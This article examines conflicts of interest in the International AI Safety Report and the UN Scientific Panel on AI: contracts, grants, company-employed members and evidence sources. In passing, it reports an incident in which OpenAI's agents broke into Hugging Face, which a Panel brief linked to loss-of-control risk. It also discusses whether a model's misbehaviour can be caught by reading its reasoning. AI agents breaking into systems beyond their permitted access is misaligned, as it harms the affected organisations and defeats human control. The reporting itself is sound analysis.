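The first tie is to Mila. In August 2024 the British government gave the institute a £200,000 contract for the first report without inviting competitors, on the grounds that only Mila could do the work (official notice: DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, 2024). In April 2025 DSIT announced that it would award Mila a £720,000 contract, also without inviting competitors, to hire and pay the writers and production staff for the next edition. The department's May notice, again titled *International Resource* (2025), confirmed the sum and an end date of 31 March 2026.

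DSIT's main reason was that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio, and employing them through "Yoshua's organisation" would create a direct link. This was a sensible way to keep them independent of the government, which was paying for the work. But Bengio, as Chair, also chose the writers, his own institute paid them, and he had the last word on what they wrote, so a writer who disagreed with him had several reasons not to press the point.

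The April notice records that officials prepared a conflicts assessment but does not give its contents. According to Kahl (2026) in *One Expert, Many Seats*, an article in the newsletter Governing Silence, a member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish the assessment or a summary. A minister replied that the law required only confirmation that the assessment existed, which the government had already given.

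The second tie is to LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop what it calls a safe-by-design AI system. LawZero, not Bengio personally, received a grant from the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. According to Kahl, the government told the Lords in a second answer that the grant was worth up to £697,756 over 21 months and would cover staff costs and overheads.

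Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board. The UK government named him to the board in July 2025, on the day the fund launched and applications opened. The government told the Lords that the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". The UK AI Security Institute describes a selection process consistent with this. It received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101, then had expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the full proposals. Sixty projects received funding.

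This is good evidence that Bengio did not award money to his own organisation. It doesn't show whether he helped to shape the call for proposals that LawZero later answered. Kahl points out that this depends on whether anyone consulted the board before the launch. The government also did not answer the part of the Lords question about what interests the board's members declared and when they had to step aside. Kahl presents these gaps as questions for the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio.

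What the grant funds matters more for the Safety Report than how LawZero won it. The 2026 edition has a section on technical safeguards, and LawZero is developing one. If governments conclude from the Safety Report that existing methods are inadequate, LawZero will find it easier to raise money. Bengio held these views before LawZero existed, so the grant is unlikely to have changed his mind. By the usual definition, he still has a professional interest in the conclusions, however sincere he is. The edition discloses that interest only by printing "LawZero" after his name.

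The grant also connects Bengio distantly to the companies. The UK AI Security Institute lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the fund's backers. Zico Kolter, one of Bengio's colleagues on the advisory board, is also on the board of OpenAI, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported. On a strict reading, this would make Bengio, the Chair of the Safety Report, a company-linked expert. But the link seems much less important than LawZero's stake in the subject, because the companies' money is mixed with that of several governments and charities, and Bengio has supported rules the companies dislike.

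The British government has been more open than this in another case. When Matt Clifford, the chair of its research agency ARIA, took a job at Anthropic in 2026, a parliamentary committee asked how officials would handle the conflict. The minister responsible, McDonald (2026), replied with a letter setting out the terms, which included recusal from decisions that could disproportionately benefit Anthropic. Clifford had already decided to resign, and the terms applied during a short transition before he left. His conflict was more direct than any of Bengio's, but the government could easily have written a similar letter about the Mila contract and LawZero.

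### A company researcher as a reviewer

The hypothetical safety researcher would probably not become a writer of the Safety Report. No published rule excludes her, but Bengio chooses the writers, and he chose none from frontier AI companies for the 2026 edition.

An AI company could name an employee who owns its shares as one of its reviewers. She would then receive the consolidated draft, including the passage on whether people can catch a model's misbehaviour by reading its reasoning. The published procedures would not require her to declare her shares, and she would not have to step aside from passages about her company, since she would be asked to review so that she could comment on them. The company's lawyers might also have to review her comments, and they could remove the most useful ones.

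Suppose the draft calls the method reliable, but her unpublished tests show that it fails on her company's newest model, and her contract prevents her from saying so. She could write that the sentence seems too confident, but the writers couldn't tell whether she had evidence or just a different opinion. They might soften the sentence or leave it alone. If her company later published the tests in a system card, the writers of the next edition could cite them, but only in the form the company chose to release.

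She could also comment privately as an informal reviewer. In that case the Safety Report would print her name without her employer's.

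## How the UN Panel handles members employed by companies

The UN Panel, unlike the Safety Report, has company employees among its authors. At least six of its 40 members work at companies that develop AI, and they are full members. The General Assembly made this possible in August 2025, when it set up the Panel through a resolution with a single paragraph on conflicts of interest.

### What governments agreed

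Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires candidates to give "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest" as part of their nomination and members to keep disclosing them after their appointment. Conflicts can include any financial, professional or personal interest that may affect a person's impartiality or independence. This wording is broad enough to cover shares and consulting fees, and arguably a duty of confidentiality. No question on the IPCC's form deals directly with such a duty.

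Members serve in a personal capacity, meaning they do not represent their employers or governments. At the Panel's first meeting, the UN Secretary-General said this made their work independent of any government, company or institution (Guterres, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). Serving in a personal capacity should at least protect members from instructions, but it doesn't change who pays them or release them from confidentiality agreements.

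The resolution also allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. This prevents one company from dominating the Panel but doesn't limit the total number of company employees, so twenty companies with two employees each could have filled all 40 seats.

Governments had a stricter model available. The UN circulated a first draft of its plans for the panel in March 2025. In May, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested separate advisory councils for companies and civil society. Experts with industry ties could have joined the working groups, but no more than three in each. The initiative presented this as a more inclusive approach, which implies that it expected the main committee to be stricter. The final resolution includes neither the councils nor the limit.

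Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026) that governments widely agreed that the Panel should be independent of big technology companies, but argued about their own role. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the Panel ran and more say in who joined it, and richer countries refused. The governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they settled for what Oweke calls a "vague resolution".

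### What the resolution leaves open

The resolution doesn't name anyone to judge the declarations. It doesn't require the UN to publish them or require members to step aside from work on passages about their employers, and it has no procedure for removing a member with a serious conflict.

UN officials may have checked the candidates' declarations. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the more than 2,600 candidates before Guterres recommended 40, according to his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The selection criteria in the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* cover expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance, but don't specify what kind of conflict would rule someone out.

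The General Assembly appointed all 40 candidates in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the United States objected that the UN had exceeded its mandate. Ukraine, which abstained, raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, which doesn't name the expert or describe the conflict.

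It is even less clear who checks for conflicts now that the members are in office. At the IPCC, member governments adopted the conflict-of-interest policy. The UN Panel has to write its own rules, and Oweke expects the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to do it. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden reported in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that neither the Panel's first report nor the documents about its organisation explained how it secured its independence. The Panel does not appear to have published conflict-of-interest rules since.

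If the co-chairs judge the declarations, they will also have to deal with their own. One co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, also chairs the Safety Report, and his nonprofit, LawZero, has a British government grant. The other, Maria Ressa, is a Nobel Peace Prize laureate who co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler.

The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel lists disclosure and service in a personal capacity as the safeguards that keep its advice impartial, and doesn't mention recusal. It adds that the UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings, and that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. These limits protect the Panel from political pressure, especially compared with the IPCC, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. But they don't reduce any conflict of interest that a member has from working for Meta.

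### Who the members are

Four members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the United Nations' official list, *Panel Members*. Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind, and Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya. Silvio Savarese is the chief scientist of Salesforce, a business software company, and also a professor at Stanford.

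Two more members hold senior posts at companies. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own AI models. Román Orús co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientific officer.

The four members employed by American companies are listed under France, Germany, Ethiopia and Italy. The two members listed under the United States, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are university professors. The Panel therefore has twice as many employees of American companies as US nationals, and the limit on nationality did not prevent this.

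None of the Panel's 40 members is listed as working for OpenAI or Anthropic. Of the six company employees, only Nickel's biography mentions frontier AI. The others may know more than their short biographies show, but Tadesse's lab, for example, works with governments and nonprofits on practical applications. The UN accepted the conflicts of interest that come with company staff, but still got nobody from two of the companies whose knowledge it most needs.

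Oweke doubts that the Panel can stay free of industry influence with four members from big American technology companies. He points out that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees. But the six members from industry cannot outvote the rest of the 40-member Panel, and without them it would know less about how companies build and sell AI.

Other members have less obvious ties to companies. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in China. The list does not show whether Wang still owns Alibaba shares. Vukosi Marivate, a professor in Pretoria, co-founded the company Lelapa AI, and Piotr Sankowski, a professor in Warsaw, co-founded MIM Solutions. The biography of Haitao Song, from China, doesn't include an employer.

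These may all be harmless. A member could have sold every share years ago or never owned any, and the UN may have a form on file that records this. But the public has only the biographies, which are mostly two or three sentences long and are meant as introductions rather than declarations of interests.

### How the members wrote the first report

The Panel published its *Preliminary Report* (2026) on 1 July, less than five months after its members were appointed. At a briefing for the General Assembly on 19 June, recorded in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Bengio described how the members produced the report. They split into seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to child safety, and each member ranked the groups and chose where to work. Members could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A smaller editorial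 group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent decisions about the text.

Bengio did not mention members having to declare an interest in a passage or step aside. The process made it harder for a company employee to add a favourable sentence unnoticed, because 39 colleagues could read the draft. But it also let the employee comment on every chapter, including those about their employer's products.

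The Panel worked by consensus, which may give a cautious company employee more influence than a vote would, because a member who wants a warning toned down can keep disagreeing with it. Ressa told the Assembly that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, and that the report was therefore "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The report notes that no member endorses every point, so nobody had a strict veto, and there is no evidence that any company employee used the process in this way. Ressa said that the members had felt the pull of both governments and an industry-funded field, and had "held the line".

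Readers can't check that from the report. It should document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, but Tucker and colleagues complain that it smooths over disagreements. If it had set out the competing views on a disputed finding, readers could at least have judged whether the milder one was better justified.

### Who pays for the Panel

The resolution asks the UN to support the Panel from existing resources. It also encourages governments, foundations and private companies to contribute voluntarily, and the UN must disclose these contributions. An AI company could therefore legally help fund the body that assesses its products.

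The preliminary report names as donors the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with money from the technology industry. None of them is an AI company. Tucker and colleagues object that the report doesn't give the amounts, say whether donors gave money or help in kind, or disclose any conditions. This disclosure arguably falls short of the resolution too. Without the amounts, readers can't tell whether a donor paid for a few plane tickets or most of the Panel's work.

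The UN is short of money, which could make a company's offer hard to refuse. When a journalist asked Guterres in February how the UN would pay for the Panel, he replied that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding", according to the transcript of *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. In June, Bengio asked governments to help fund more in-person meetings like the one the Panel held in Madrid in April.

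Members are not paid for their work on the Panel. Most attended two or three Panel meetings a week while writing the report, so their employers were in effect contributing staff time. This applies to universities as much as to companies, but a company can more easily spare someone.

### Whose evidence the Panel uses

The Panel reviews existing research, so it depends heavily on what companies choose to publish. Ressa acknowledged this at the UN press briefing on 1 July, saying that only developers can see how their systems behave in the real world and "everyone else gets what they choose to share". The preliminary report also warns that developers do many of the safety assessments of their own systems.

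Tucker and colleagues argue that the report then relies on the same kind of evidence for its claims about what AI can do, without explaining how it corrects for the source. They mention benchmark scores and forecasts of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

The report's box on dangerous cyber capabilities is a good test of this criticism. It discusses Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026, citing the model's skill at hacking. Anthropic let selected organisations use it to secure their software under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a scathing post on a personal blog, the box's three references for its claims about Mythos are two of Anthropic's own pages and a post by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and took part in Glasswing.

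The blog calls this a closed circle, which is slightly unfair to Mozilla. Mozilla maintains its own code and could check whether the flaws Mythos found there were real. But Mozilla's experience isn't enough to establish how dangerous the model would be against other targets, and Anthropic benefits when people believe it has built something exceptionally powerful. If the blog describes the references correctly, Tucker and colleagues are right about this finding.

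In June 2026, Epoch AI published an outside review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The Panel couldn't have used the review, since its report's figures run only to May. But the Panel could have told readers that its evidence came from the developer and a partner.

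The criticism applies to some parts of the report more than others. At the July briefing, Ressa said that the private sector had produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, which closely matches Stanford HAI's count. Outsiders can count released models even when companies don't disclose how they trained them, because a release is hard to conceal.

The Panel may also get information from companies privately. According to *UN Secretary‑General submits 40 nominees for independent scientific AI panel* (2026), an AI-written summary from Citizen Portal, a UN official told reporters in February that the Panel would engage with private laboratories in both directions, with safeguards against conflicts of interest. The resolution lets the Panel consult outside experts informally but requires disclosure only from candidates and members, so a company scientist could advise a working group without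 declaring anything.

In September the Panel published a brief on the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief combined evidence from the incident with wider research on agents that pursue their own goals. OpenAI and Hugging Face held the original records, so the Panel presumably had to rely on what they and their investigators disclosed. Bengio said in the press release that the case raised serious questions about how developers currently train AI agents. He may well be right, but he also has an interest in the question, because his nonprofit, LawZero, is working on an alternative.

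Tucker and colleagues had already raised a similar concern about the preliminary report in July. They thought it gave more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harm caused by existing systems, and that this emphasis matched the research interests of some prominent members. They did not question anyone's integrity, but they wanted the Panel to explain how it had chosen its priorities.

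### The donors behind OpenAI and Anthropic

Later in September, the dispute turned to the Panel's indirect ties to AI companies. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, an investigation for the British news site Byline Times, Ahmed (2026) reported close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

The resolution requires members to disclose their conflicts of interest, so the UN should already know about some. If the UN acknowledged that conflicts exist, that would show that members had disclosed them, not that anyone had slanted the report. It would be more serious if the UN had known about a significant conflict and let the member work on the affected passages without restriction.

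Whether a funder benefits from an AI company's success also depends on how they financed it. An investor who owns shares in Anthropic gains if it succeeds, while someone who donated to OpenAI when it was purely a nonprofit doesn't necessarily gain from its success today. If the Anthropic investor also funds a Panel member's institute, the member has a reason to avoid upsetting the investor, even if the member owns no shares. Readers would need the members' declarations to tell these cases apart.

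Tucker and colleagues had asked the Panel in July to publish all its members' declarations and set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on recusal. They cited the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. They also disclosed their own interests in a few lines at the end of the article: Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and their laboratory receives money from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation. An editor's note added that the article's publisher, Tech Policy Press, had received funding from the Omidyar Network, one of the Panel's donors.

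### A company researcher on the Panel

The hypothetical safety researcher could apply to join the UN Panel when the current members' terms end in 2029, if governments keep the panel going. Her job would not disqualify her, though it probably would disqualify her from the EU's scientific panel. If she were American, her nationality would be a bigger obstacle, because she would be competing with every other American candidate for two seats.

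A company employee applying to join the Panel would have to declare her salary and any shares. She should also declare any confidentiality agreement, since it is a professional interest that may affect her independence. Under the current rules, she would have no way of knowing who would decide whether these interests mattered, and by what standard.

Once appointed, she could choose the working group on the science of AI and help write the passage on whether people can catch a model's misbehaviour by reading its reasoning. The resolution would not require her to step aside, though she could decide to. If she did, the Panel would lose the member who knew most about the subject, and her colleagues might not know why.

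If she stayed, she still couldn't reveal her unpublished tests. But if a draft called the method reliable and her tests contradicted it, she could refuse to agree to the word "reliable". Because the Panel works by consensus, her colleagues would have to take the objection seriously. They might well remove the word, which would make the report more accurate. But she could block a true sentence that hurt her company in the same way, and in either case her colleagues would have to trust her without being able to check her reasons.
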